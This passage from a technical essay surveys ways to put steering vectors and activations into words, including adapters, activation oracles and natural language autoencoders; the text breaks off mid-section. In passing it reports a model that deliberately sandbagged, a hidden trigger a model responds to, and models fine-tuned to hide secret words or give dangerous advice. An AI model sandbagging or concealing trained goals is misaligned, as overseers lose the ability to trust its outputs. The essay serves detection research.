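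Amplifying a vector before patching it in is sometimes enough to get a sensible description. In *Superscopes*, Jacobi and Niv (2025) examined the outputs of a transformer's MLP sublayers, which process each token position separately. Such an output is the difference between the residual stream after the sublayer and the stream before it, so it resembles a steering vector more than an ordinary activation does. These outputs almost never gave a sensible explanation when patched in unchanged, so Jacobi and Niv first multiplied them by a factor α. For the last token of "Red Hot Chili Peppers", the explanation was "Chemical Compound" at α = 3, "Rock band" at α = 9, and "Band from California" at α = 12.

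The evidence consists mostly of a few short, famous phrases. In a larger comparison, Jacobi and Niv counted an explanation as successful if a sentence-similarity model scored it above 0.3, a threshold they chose by inspection. They tried many values of α, so amplification had more chances to succeed than a single unamplified reading. A similarity score also requires a reference text, which someone with an unexplained steering vector doesn't have. Still, the examples show that a nonsensical explanation at one scale is very weak evidence that a vector has no describable content.

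### Learning the mapping from labeled vectors

Pepper and colleagues replaced the search for a scale with a small amount of training. They kept the language model frozen and learned the mapping

f(h) = αh + b

where α is a single number and b is a vector, called the bias, that is the same for every input. If the residual stream has d numbers, the adapter has d + 1 parameters, or 4,097 for Llama 3.1 8B. The result replaces the placeholder's embedding before the first layer. Because the model's weights do not change, the explaining model is the same one that the vector came from. Rivera and Africa's fine-tuning, by contrast, badly damaged one model's mathematics.

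The training data were pairs of a vector h and a label y. For each pair, gradient descent adjusted the adapter to make the label more likely as a continuation of the explanation prompt:

minimize over α, b: −Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, f(h), y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

One set paired features with labels that a language model had written, including 45,418 features from a single autoencoder. Another set covered 49,637 Wikipedia topics. Pepper and colleagues built the topic vectors using Lindsey's recipe, with the average over all topics as the contrast. Claude wrote about 17 labels per topic, each specific enough to identify the topic.

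To test the topic adapters, they used a separate model to convert each description into a vector and searched for the nearest of the roughly 50,000 topics. Recall@1 is the share of held-out topics for which the nearest topic was the correct one.

| Adapter | Recall@1, best of six scales |
|---|---|
| None, only a choice of scale | 1.3% |
| αh + b | 79.4% |
| Wh + b, with a full matrix W | 93.7% |

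The 94% result therefore comes from a much larger adapter, in which W can transform every direction differently. "Best of six" also means that the evaluation used whichever of six descriptions ranked the correct topic highest, which requires knowing the topic. With a single description at the scale used in training, the full-matrix adapter still reached 82.9%, against 0.04% without training. For a prompt about "propagating gradients back through a neural network", which was not in the data, all five descriptions identified backpropagation, a word the prompt did not contain.

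On features, the full matrix, which has 16.8 million parameters, memorized its training data. Its loss was 0.64 on the training labels but 1.74 on new ones. The best alternative added a low-rank term to αh + b, a correction that can adjust only a few dozen directions, and its loss on new labels was 1.62. Pepper and colleagues attribute the difference between topics and features to how the vectors are distributed. Over 90% of the variation among topic vectors lies in about 200 dimensions, so a large matrix has few ways to fit them individually, whereas feature vectors spread over nearly all 4,096. They ruled out the number of labels per vector as the cause by giving each topic one label and each feature six.

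The simplest adapter also carried over best to other kinds of vector, though not always well. When Pepper and colleagues trained it on topics and tested it on one set of Llama features, 39% of the generated conversations activated the feature, up from 30% without training. The full-matrix adapter reached only 22%. On Gemma 2 9B, the topic-trained version of αh + b reached 17%, which was worse than the 29% without training. Differences in layer mattered much less. One adapter trained on features from all 32 layers of Llama did slightly better than 32 separate adapters, even though its input didn't include which layer a vector came from. This is encouraging for reading a vector from layer 20 at the start of the network.

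For Llama 3.3 70B, the adapter's descriptions scored higher than the labels it was trained on. Under generation scoring, the version with a low-rank term scored 69.7%, αh + b alone scored 66.8%, and the original labels scored 50.0%. The adapter could offer six different descriptions per feature, and the researchers kept the best one and scored it again on fresh conversations. So the fairer comparison is with the original label plus five paraphrases, which scored 60.4%. The remaining advantage is plausible, because an adapter fitted to thousands of noisy labels can average out their individual errors. The event-handler feature shared its label, "The assistant should complete a code snippet", with 50 other features, and that label scored 2%. The adapter described the feature correctly at all three scales.

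Generation scoring measures which texts activate a feature, which can differ from what changes when someone adds a steering vector to the stream. Even as a test of features, the score favors one kind of description. For one feature, "Technical explanations of how software systems work" worked well for recognizing texts on which the feature was active, but no conversation written from it activated the feature. A description mentioning embedded and operating systems had the opposite results. These were among the most extreme cases Pepper and colleagues found, but they show that the best description of a vector can depend on what the description is used for.

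### What the bias supplies

The loss figures show how much each part of the adapter contributed on features. With no adapter, the loss on new labels was 4.834. Learning only α brought it to 4.543, and adding b brought it to 1.787. The best adapter reached 1.619, so the bias accounts for

(4.543 − 1.787) / (4.834 − 1.619) ≈ 0.86

of the total gain, which Pepper and colleagues give as roughly 85%. This is a share of the improvement in predicting labels, and much of a label is predictable without knowing the feature. Labels have a typical length and style, and the researchers ended each with a closing quotation mark so that the model would learn to stop.

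To see what b contains, they gave the adapters a vector of zeros, since f(0) = b. An adapter trained on topics described "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". Another, for a different model, described an Ebola outbreak. An adapter trained on features wrote "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives". A reader could easily mistake this last output for a finding, because it looks just like a description of a steered behavior.

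In another experiment, they trained an adapter on labels written entirely in capitals and varied the scale of the input vector.

| Scale | Descriptions in capitals | Conversations that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 12.6% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

At low scales, the bias dominates and the model writes a generic description in the style of the training labels. As the scale rises, the input outweighs the bias, and the style and eventually the accuracy get worse. For the event-handler feature, the adapter's description was about explaining a new concept at scale 0.5, correctly named event handling at 1.3, and was about prepositions by 5.5.

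The adapter therefore supplies a prior over descriptions, meaning a tendency to produce certain kinds before the vector has any influence. That doesn't make the readout an illusion. For any two vectors,

f(h₁) − f(h₂) = α(h₁ − h₂)

so the bias cancels, and any systematic difference between two descriptions must come from the vectors. A prior alone would give every topic much the same description and could not find the right one among 50,000 in 79% of cases. But the prior can decide what *sort* of thing the description mentions and fill in whatever the vector leaves open. Anyone using an adapter on an unknown vector should also run it on zeros and on random vectors of the same length, and distrust anything that appears in all of them.

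### Comparing a description with what the model could have said

Larger models might give better descriptions simply because they know more about the topics. To separate this from better reading of vectors, Pepper and colleagues also prompted each model to describe a topic in plain words without naming it, as in the party game Taboo, and scored these descriptions by the same search. The Taboo score estimates how well the model can describe the topic at all, so it sets an approximate ceiling for the adapter. They report the following results for four Qwen 2.5 models, measured by recall@100, which counts a success if the right topic is among the nearest 100.

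| Model size | Prompted description | Trained adapter | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 93.4% | 74.4% | 19.0 |
| 14B | 97.6% | 77.2% | 20.4 |
| 32B | 97.6% | 81.4% | 16.2 |
| 72B | 97.7% | 84.8% | 13.0 |

Prompted descriptions stopped improving at 14B, but the adapter's descriptions kept improving, so greater knowledge of the topics cannot explain the whole gain. Part of it may come from the extra parameters that a full-matrix adapter has in larger models, which usually have wider residual streams. That can't explain the improvement from 14B to 32B, because those two models have streams of the same width. But this improvement is less certain, because the table averages over the middle half of each model's layers, and at each model's single best layer the 32B model did worse than the 14B one.

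The gap also shows that, in the 7B model, the adapter failed to convey at least 19% of the topics even though the model could describe them when prompted. Without training, recall@100 was below 2% at every size, so more than nine in ten topics were describable but missed. This comparison did not tune the scale for the untrained method. In Llama 3.1 8B, trying six scales raised the untrained method's recall@100 to 17%, so most topics were still missed. A failure of untrained patching is therefore almost no evidence that a target is ineffable.

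Researchers cannot measure the ceiling for a steering vector whose behavior is undescribed, because the prompt would have to mention that behavior. They can only measure it for other vectors from the same model whose target behaviors are easy to state, and assume that the ceiling for the undescribed behavior is similar.

### Topic vectors are not behavior vectors

That is a large assumption here. Every topic in the experiment is the title of an encyclopedia article, so it has a name, and Claude could write 17 labels for it. The experiment's vectors record what the model is about to discuss, whereas a steering vector for patience changes how the model discusses any topic, so "What is the meaning of X?" may be a poor question to ask about it. An adapter trained on Wikipedia has also learned to answer with people, places and events, so it might describe the patience vector as a famous teacher.

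Success with more complicated activations only partly answers this worry. Pepper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", and the model answered "Athens" without mentioning Plato. Their adapter recovered the missing name for 91% of 500 such sentences, compared with 56% without training. But they generated thousands of descriptions per sentence, covering every layer and token, and the names were again the kind of thing the adapter had learned to produce. Among sentences where both methods succeeded, only about 4% of the adapter's descriptions contained the name.

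An adapter trained on behavior vectors would be a better test. Pepper and colleagues trained and tested only on topics, features and activations like those above. De Schamphelaere and colleagues have tried vectors for 119 behaviors, but on models trained more extensively to read activations. Even the better test would be limited, because each training pair needs a label, so the adapter would learn its prior entirely from behaviors that someone had already described.

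## Models trained to put activations into words

An adapter changes how a vector enters a language model and leaves the model frozen. A verbalizer is a model trained more heavily to take activations as input and write text about them. It can learn more than an adapter, but it normally needs examples of correct answers, which don't exist for behaviors that nobody has described. Researchers have got around this either by asking only about things they put into the text themselves, so that they know the answers, or by checking whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description.

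### Answering questions about activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced the question-answering approach in 2024 and called it LatentQA. According to *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the LatentQA training data are synthetic conversations in which an instruction tells the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The researchers record activations from the conversation and fine-tune a model to answer questions about them, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The right answer comes from the instruction. For some examples they record only the later parts of the conversation, so the verbalizer has to rely on traces the instruction left there. These data suit steering vectors better than encyclopedia titles do, because many of the answers describe how an assistant behaves.

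Karvonen and colleagues broadened the training and called the resulting models Activation Oracles. A question to an oracle contains the number of the layer the activations came from, one placeholder per activation, and then ordinary text. After the oracle's second layer, Karvonen and colleagues add each activation to its placeholder, using the same length-matching rule as De Schamphelaere and colleagues.

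They added seven sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a movie review is positive, to the LatentQA conversations. They also added a task that needs no labels, in which the oracle receives the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. The full mixture had about a million examples, and training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model took only 10 hours on one high-end GPU.

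The hardest test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to play Taboo. Each gives hints about its own secret word, such as "moon", but never says it, and the word does not appear in the training data. Karvonen and colleagues recorded activations while prompting each model to reveal its word, then asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time. The best earlier method that also used the model's internals converts activations directly into word probabilities, and it was right 4% of the time. On another test, in which a Llama model follows a coded instruction without revealing it, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind. The oracle's training included no activations from fine-tuned models, so what it learned about reading activations carried over to them.

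The oracle had help, because the researchers knew there was a secret word and asked for it. They wrote two questions for each test and kept the one that did better on separate validation data. Someone with an unexplained steering vector can't choose a question this way and may only be able to ask what the vector does.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained oracles for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. Questions can also lead an oracle to make things up. When they asked an oracle about a case in which the model had sandbagged (deliberately answered badly) on a question about electronic locks, it gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. They note that their small training set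 probably made both problems worse.

In the same experiments, giving the oracles more training in reading activations before the question-answering stage improved them. A simple exercise, reproducing up to 50 tokens that preceded an activation, often worked about as well as one that required far more resources. But after two or three million examples of the simple exercise, the oracle attempted to reproduce the preceding text on one test instead of answering the question.

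### Rebuilding the activation from its description

The more expensive exercise was Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main invention, the natural language autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a few dictionary entries, while this one rebuilds it from a piece of English. It has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer reads an activation h through a placeholder in a fixed prompt and writes a description z. The reconstructor, a copy of the model cut off after the layer that h came from, reads only z and outputs a vector R(z). Training minimizes the squared error between the two vectors:

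L = average over h and z of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where the verbalizer samples z after reading h.

The reconstructor R learns by ordinary regression, because its output changes smoothly with its weights. The verbalizer outputs discrete words, so its training uses reinforcement learning. It samples several descriptions z of the same activation h, each description gets the reward −‖h − R(z)‖², and training makes the higher-scoring descriptions more likely.

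This objective doesn't require the text to be readable English, or even to relate to the activation's meaning. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, training was unstable and the descriptions were nonsense. They therefore gave both parts a warm start by first training them on pairs of summaries and activations. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries from text snippets, focusing on what a language model would use to predict the next words. During the later training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's word choices close to those it had learned from the summaries.

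They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), both of length 1, as in the real training. Their mean is (0, 0), and each is at a squared distance of 1 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) for the first, the squared error is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08. If it returns (−0.8, 0.6) for the second, the error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. The average error is 0.24, so the fraction is 1 − 0.24/1 = 0.76. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the mean would score 0.

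The warm start typically gave a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raised it to 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the fraction from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

The main advantage over an oracle is that nobody has to think of a question. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the descriptions had referred to Russian well before the reply began, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. They doubt that anyone would have thought to ask an oracle the right question.

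### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

The reconstructor can also turn an edited description into a steering vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which the model normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference:

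Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

They then added Δ at the line break only, rescaled to a multiple α of the activation's own length:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers count the steering as successful only about half the time, because some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on an older model, Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

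Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the vector may only have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward, and the resulting vector produced more odd numbers than a random vector did. This is better evidence that the text captured something the model was using, though the researchers could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

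Both experiments convert text into vectors. They show that the reconstructor can turn a change of wording into a change of behavior, but they don't show that the verbalizer can describe a steering vector built another way.

### Giving the verbalizer a steering vector

The researchers trained the verbalizer on complete activations, so the easiest way to test it on a steering vector is to add the vector to the model and give the verbalizer the steered activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) did this with contrastive vectors for 58 concepts, adapted from Lindsey's list. They added each vector at layer 12 of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but had trained the verbalizer on layer 24. The verbalizer named the concept more reliably from the activation at layer 12 or 18 than from the one at layer 24. A version that read 28 layers at once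 also did better. So a description can omit a steered concept because the activation came from the wrong layer.

To get a vector for something less like a noun, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues subtracted activations on a control prompt from activations on a matching prompt that told the model it was being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, adding this vector to Opus 4.6 made the descriptions mention a test more often, and subtracting it made them do so less often. This happened even on evaluations where the model never mentioned a test in its own answers. But a judge model only had to check 50 descriptions per transcript for one known theme, which is much easier than working out an unknown behavior from them.

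A bare steering vector is a harder input because it lacks the component that all the model's activations share. The subtraction that produced the vector removed that component, and the verbalizer was trained only on activations that include it.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied inputs of this kind with the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models. One of their four experiments combined the activations of different words within a single model, one used complete activations from fine-tuned models, and two used differences between the activations of a fine-tuned model and those of its original. None of the experiments used a vector that they had tested by steering.

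The word experiment used analogies. For example, Paris is to France as Rome is to Italy, so the activation for "France" plus the one for "Rome" minus the one for "Paris" should give something like "Italy". Across 30,176 such combinations, the descriptions included the missing word 80–87% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never included the subtracted word. Simple association rarely explains this, because the rate was still 77–82% for analogies in which the verbalizer never mentioned "Italy" when given the activation for "Rome" alone. These rates are for activations recorded at the word itself, and they often fell sharply at later positions in the prompt.

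This is impressive arithmetic, but adding two activations and subtracting one leaves one copy of the shared component. If c is that component, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ are what is particular to "Paris", "France" and "Rome", the result is

(c + s₂) + (c + s₃) − (c + s₁) = c + s₂ + s₃ − s₁

The combined vector is therefore more like an ordinary activation than a steering vector is, and the high scores may not carry over.

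The next experiment tested whether an autoencoder trained for one model can read the activations of a fine-tuned version. For Taboo versions of the three smaller models, the fraction of variance explained changed by between −0.05 and +0.10 on average. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell by 0.31 on prompts that asked for the secret word, where fine-tuning had also moved the activations furthest. The activations of a version of Qwen with heavy further training on computer code were no longer readable at all. Strong steering also moves activations far, so it could make them harder to read too.

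Activation differences between models come closest to steering vectors in form. For each of 20 Taboo versions of each model, Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran neutral prompts, such as a request for a riddle, through both the fine-tuned model and the original. They gave the verbalizer the difference between the two activations, sampled four descriptions, and counted a success if any contained the secret word. For most of the Taboo models, they recovered the word from at least one token position. The best positions were often the formatting tokens before the user's message, where the difference is the same whatever the user asks. But some successes were accidental. With Qwen, "book" appeared in descriptions for 40% of the differences from models with a different secret word.

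A single secret word is still an easy target, so they also tested a behavior, using three Qwen models fine-tuned to give dangerous advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An investigating model read the descriptions, guessed what the fine-tuning had been for, and received a grade from 1 to 5. The table compares this method with two other ways of reading the same kind of difference and with simply questioning the fine-tuned model. The method in the first column, from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, combines patching with steering.

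| Fine-tuned on | Patching and steering | Activation Oracle | Autoencoder | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The oracle used the 2025 training recipe, without the better training data and inputs that Bauer and colleagues introduced in 2026. The autoencoder did worst of the three methods that use activations, apparently because its descriptions usually begin with the genre and format of a text. One described a "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". Only some of the descriptions mentioned the subject, and the final guess rarely included the fact that the advice was *bad*. Descriptions of a patience vector might similarly begin with a tutorial or textbook format and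 never mention patience.

In the last experiment, the verbalizer was trained further on analogies and on differences from six Taboo models, with a bonus for naming the correct word. On seven other Taboo models, the share of descriptions naming the secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen 7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 12B. So part of the original failure came from the unfamiliar input. But the bonus requires knowing the correct word, so the method loses the advantage of training without labels. Another drawback is that, with a smaller bonus, the Qwen verbalizer learned to write about secrets and guessing games at nearly every position, whatever the input.

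Researchers can steer with differences between models, as the patching-and-steering method does, but Blasi Núñez and colleagues did not add theirs to a model to see what changed. Their results therefore concern where a vector came from. The failed teacher vector, for example, made answers longer but no more patient. A verbalizer might describe the patient examples quite well and still be wrong about the vector's effect.

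### Invented details

Verbalizers often produce descriptions with made-up details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that one description of a text about Korean historical records named a royal chronicle that the text never mentioned. They also found that broad claims about a text's theme were true more often than names or quotations, and that even false claims were usually related to its subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true. False claims stayed about as common throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

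Across many descriptions, deleting a true claim tended to increase the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. The effect was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

The most useful of these checks cannot be applied to a steering vector, because there is no original text to compare the description with and a single vector has no neighboring tokens. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend comparing the descriptions with those of other differences, which would have shown that "book" was a default.

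Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the verbalizer's made-up claims. For the last 50 steps of training, a judge model rewarded claims that were verifiably true of the text and penalized false ones, which substantially improved accuracy. When they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which would make them poor instructions. Even the 50 steps made the verbalizer somewhat worse at naming steered concepts, possibly because the judge checks claims against the text, which doesn't contain the steered concept.

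### Reading the activation or reconstructing the text

Another worry is text inversion, in which a verbalizer works out what text produced an activation and describes that text, without telling us anything about the model that a reader of the text wouldn't already know. Training encourages this, since an oracle practices predicting nearby tokens, and quoting the text is a good way to help a reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes quoted whole sentences. They point out that a description of under 500 tokens cannot reproduce their longer training texts in full, but it could still consist mostly of quotations and summary.

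The Taboo results are a good reply, because the secret word is not in the text. Bazzani and Mossing offer another. They asked their Qwen model to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of a few activations than when given the text itself. So the descriptions contained something that the model couldn't report from reading alone. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, though, so this information was not hidden from every reader.

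The evidence is weaker for claims about *why* a model does something. Bazzani and Mossing gave a judge descriptions of cases where a model had answered a multiple-choice question wrongly after seeing a misleading hint, and asked whether the hint had caused the error. Scores on this test stopped improving early, and none of their changes to the training helped. They also cite later work by Karvonen and others, which found that several methods of reading activations, including these autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behavior. A steering vector's effect also depends on how the model would have behaved otherwise.

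A difference-in-means vector doesn't come from a single text, so a verbalizer has no source text to quote. A verbalizer that tends to describe texts could instead describe what the examples used to build the vector have in common, or invent a document that would have produced a similar vector. The genre labels in the dangerous-advice experiment seem to come from this tendency.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

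Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the success criterion. They argue that a description only has to distinguish an activation from others to allow it to be rebuilt, and can be wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a state described as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of these words. If so, the score would be the same even if the claim about softening bad news were false or missing.

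The descriptions can identify activations. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar pair of models, reported 95.7% retrieval among 1,000 candidates. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how much they do beyond this, using one of the released autoencoders for Qwen 7B. The reconstructor turned each description into a vector, and the test selected the description whose vector was closest to the true activation. It selected the right description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. Denamganaï then had another model change a single claim in each description, for instance replacing "trademark" with "copyright" in a description of a question about trademark law. The test selected the original over the altered version only 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47% to 73%), which may be no better than chance.

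This is because the reconstructor's output was already about 22 degrees away from the true activation, and changing one claim increased this error by 0.06 degrees on average. Substituting the description of another conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees.

These figures come from a draft that tests one autoencoder on 35 conversations, and they assume that the unaltered descriptions were true. Verbalizers often invent details, so some of the original claims were probably false, and there was no reason to expect those to score better than the altered versions. The 60% may therefore understate how well the reconstructor separates true claims from false ones. Even so, a method that barely distinguishes "trademark" from "copyright" can't be relied on to distinguish "explains patiently" from "explains slowly".

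The rabbit and reward edits show that at least some words in a description matter a lot. Šekrst and Geld accept this but say that the edited words pick out a different activation, and that only the change in the model's behavior showed what that activation did. They suggest a routine check in which a researcher would change one claim in a description, reconstruct an activation from each version, steer the model with the difference, and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts. If the edit hardly changes the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim. This would be a useful test for descriptions of steering vectors, though it depends on the reconstructor turning the claim into the right vector.

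### Good reconstruction and good instructions

To test whether a behavior can be put into words, one needs a text that makes an unsteered model behave the same way. Reconstruction instead measures how well a model trained for a long time on the verbalizer's descriptions can turn a text back into a vector. An unsteered model prompted with the same text has had no such training and needs a request to carry out. A description such as "humorous verse, final token followed by a line break" may be very informative to the reconstructor, but it contains no request.

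The descriptions don't seem to be written in a private code. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them and translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Denamganaï found that having an outside model rewrite a description typically did about 2% as much damage as replacing it with a description of another conversation. The information is in the ordinary meaning of the text, so a person or another model could use it, though they might first need to rewrite the description as an instruction.

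The score also weights each part of a vector by its size, regardless of its effect on behavior. Suppose a vector is (3, 1), where the first number reflects that the examples were science lessons and the second makes the model patient. The description "a science lesson" might lead the reconstructor to return (3, 0). The squared error is 1 and the vector's squared length is 10, so the description recovers 90% of the vector but misses the part that makes the model patient. Scores are usually between 0.6 and 0.8, which leaves an unrecovered part easily large enough to contain a behavior.

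Bazzani and Mossing checked whether the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a plausible technique when the model solved a mathematics problem without writing out its steps. These mentions became more common early in training and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. The researchers suggest that the verbalizer dropped this information to make room for details that helped the reconstructor more.

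A good instruction can also produce a poor reconstruction. "Explain this patiently" might make a model behave just as the steering vector does, even though the reconstructor turns those words into a quite different vector. Subramani and colleagues found that different vectors can produce the same output, so a poor reconstruction would not show that the instruction fails. The only way to test the instruction is to give it to an unsteered model as a prompt.

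A description that omits the behavior also doesn't show that the behavior is impossible to describe. Bazzani and Mossing give three ordinary reasons why a description may leave out useful information: the activation may not contain it, mentioning it may not help reconstruction, or the verbalizer may not yet have learned to report it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a fourth possibility, which they call speculative, that a model may hold some information in a form it cannot express in language. Their example is a hidden trigger that a model responds to but may be unable to name. Such a trigger may be a short phrase that anyone could write down, so even this would be a limit on what the model can report, not on what words can describe.

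## Describing a vector by comparing steered and unsteered outputs

Patching and verbalizers both work from the vector's numbers, which causes many of their failures, such as those from a bad scale, an unsuitable layer or an input unlike the training data. A researcher can avoid these problems by comparing the model's outputs instead. The model answers the same questions with and without steering, and a second language model, the describer, reads both sets of answers and explains how they differ. The describer runs without the vector, so steering can't distort its words, and it can be a much stronger model than the one under study. Its only evidence is the vector's effect on the text, so in the failed teacher case it would have a good chance of reporting that the answers got longer, regardless of what the builder's examples had in common.

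### The procedure

1. Choose questions and split them into two groups, one for finding differences and one for checking them. Include ordinary requests as well as situations in which the target could show itself.
2. Choose several steering strengths, from one that barely changes the answers to one just short of where the text falls apart.
3. For each question and strength, generate a few answers with the vector and a few without it, keeping all other settings the same.
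4. Show the describer batches of answers from the first group, ask what differs, and merge proposals that mean the same thing.
5. Check each proposal on the second group. A judge model sees a steered and an unsteered answer in random order, without labels, and picks the one that fits the proposal better or declares a tie.
6. Keep the proposals for which the judge picks the steered answer more often than chance would explain.

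The score of a proposal d in step 5 is

A(d) = P(judge picks the steered answer) + ½ P(tie)

so a useless proposal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

Several answers per question are necessary because a model's answers vary even without steering. Suppose half of all answers contain a bulleted list, with or without the vector. If the describer compares one steered answer with one unsteered answer, the list appears only in the steered one 25% of the time, and the describer may report it as an effect of the vector. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares models more strictly, by looking for properties that one answer has and several other answers to the same prompt all lack. With four unsteered answers, the list would appear only in the steered answer 3% of the time.

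For step 4, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) has a model list the differences for each prompt, groups similar ones into clusters, and summarizes each cluster as one hypothesis. It discards a cluster if less than 65% of its differences point toward the same model. This removes some noise, but it is a weak test. If a trait is equally common in both models' outputs, a cluster of four differences will still pass in 10 cases out of 16, because a 3 to 1 split is enough.

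### Where propose-and-verify comes from

The scheme comes from research on comparing collections of text too large to read. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, gave GPT-3 five texts from each of two collections and asked it to complete a sentence about how they differed. The prompt had no room for more, so they repeated this with different texts until they had 60 proposals. A second model then tested each proposal s on 400 random pairs, with x₁ from one collection and x₀ from the other:

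ĥ(x₁, x₀) = ½ (V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1)

Here V is 1 if the model outputs "yes" when asked whether the first text is "more s" than the second, and 0 otherwise. Asking in both orders cancels a bias toward "yes", since every pair would score ½ if the model always output "yes".

The test used 54 pairs of collections that people had already described, and the system succeeded on a pair if one of its top five descriptions was close to a human one. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded on 4 pairs by itself and on 17 when the verifier ranked its proposals. Fine-tuning it to propose differences raised this to 33, and a larger model reached 41.

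In at least one case, the system described a dataset more accurately than the researchers who had used it. Several research groups had used a well-known dataset to test how well subjective sentences could be told from objective ones. The system described one half as quotes from film reviews and the other as plot summaries. Zhong and colleagues reread the original paper and found that the dataset's creators had indeed collected the sentences that way. The dataset had been labeled by its intended use, and a steering vector may similarly be named for the behavior it targets rather than the effect it has.

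A follow-up, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), withholds half of each collection from the system and uses it only to check the discoveries. It defines a description's validity as the share of texts the description fits in one collection minus the share in the other. *VibeCheck* (2024) applies a similar scheme to the answers of different language models, showing the describer five examples at a time. It then measures how well the proposed traits identify which model wrote an answer to a held-out prompt.

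Related work describes a direction inside a model by its effect on the output. Researchers usually describe a feature from the texts that activate it, but *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can miss what the feature does. One feature in the paper was active mainly on sentences about business, but amplifying it promoted the idea of war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature represents trade wars and bidding wars, which neither suggests alone.

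Their TokenChange method amplifies a feature on 32 random prompts, finds the tokens whose scores change most, and has a language model write a description from that list. To test a description, they steered the model with the feature and with two random ones, then asked a judge which of the three sets of text the description fitted. For one group of features in Gemma 2, the judge was right 49% of the time with descriptions from activating texts and 55% with descriptions from TokenChange, where chance is 33%. A list of tokens takes little compute to produce, but it loses the order and structure of an answer. It might show that a patience vector promotes "step" and "first" without showing that the model now checks each step before moving on, so whole answers are better for describing this kind of behavior.

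### How many pairs a reader needs

Suppose a vector makes the model more likely to end an explanation by checking that the user has followed it. The model does this in 5% of answers without steering and 15% with steering. Although steering triples the rate, a reader of ten pairs would expect to see the trait in only 1.5 steered answers and 0.5 unsteered ones. There is a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) that no steered answer has it. If a reader needs to see the trait three times before noticing a pattern, the chances are as follows.

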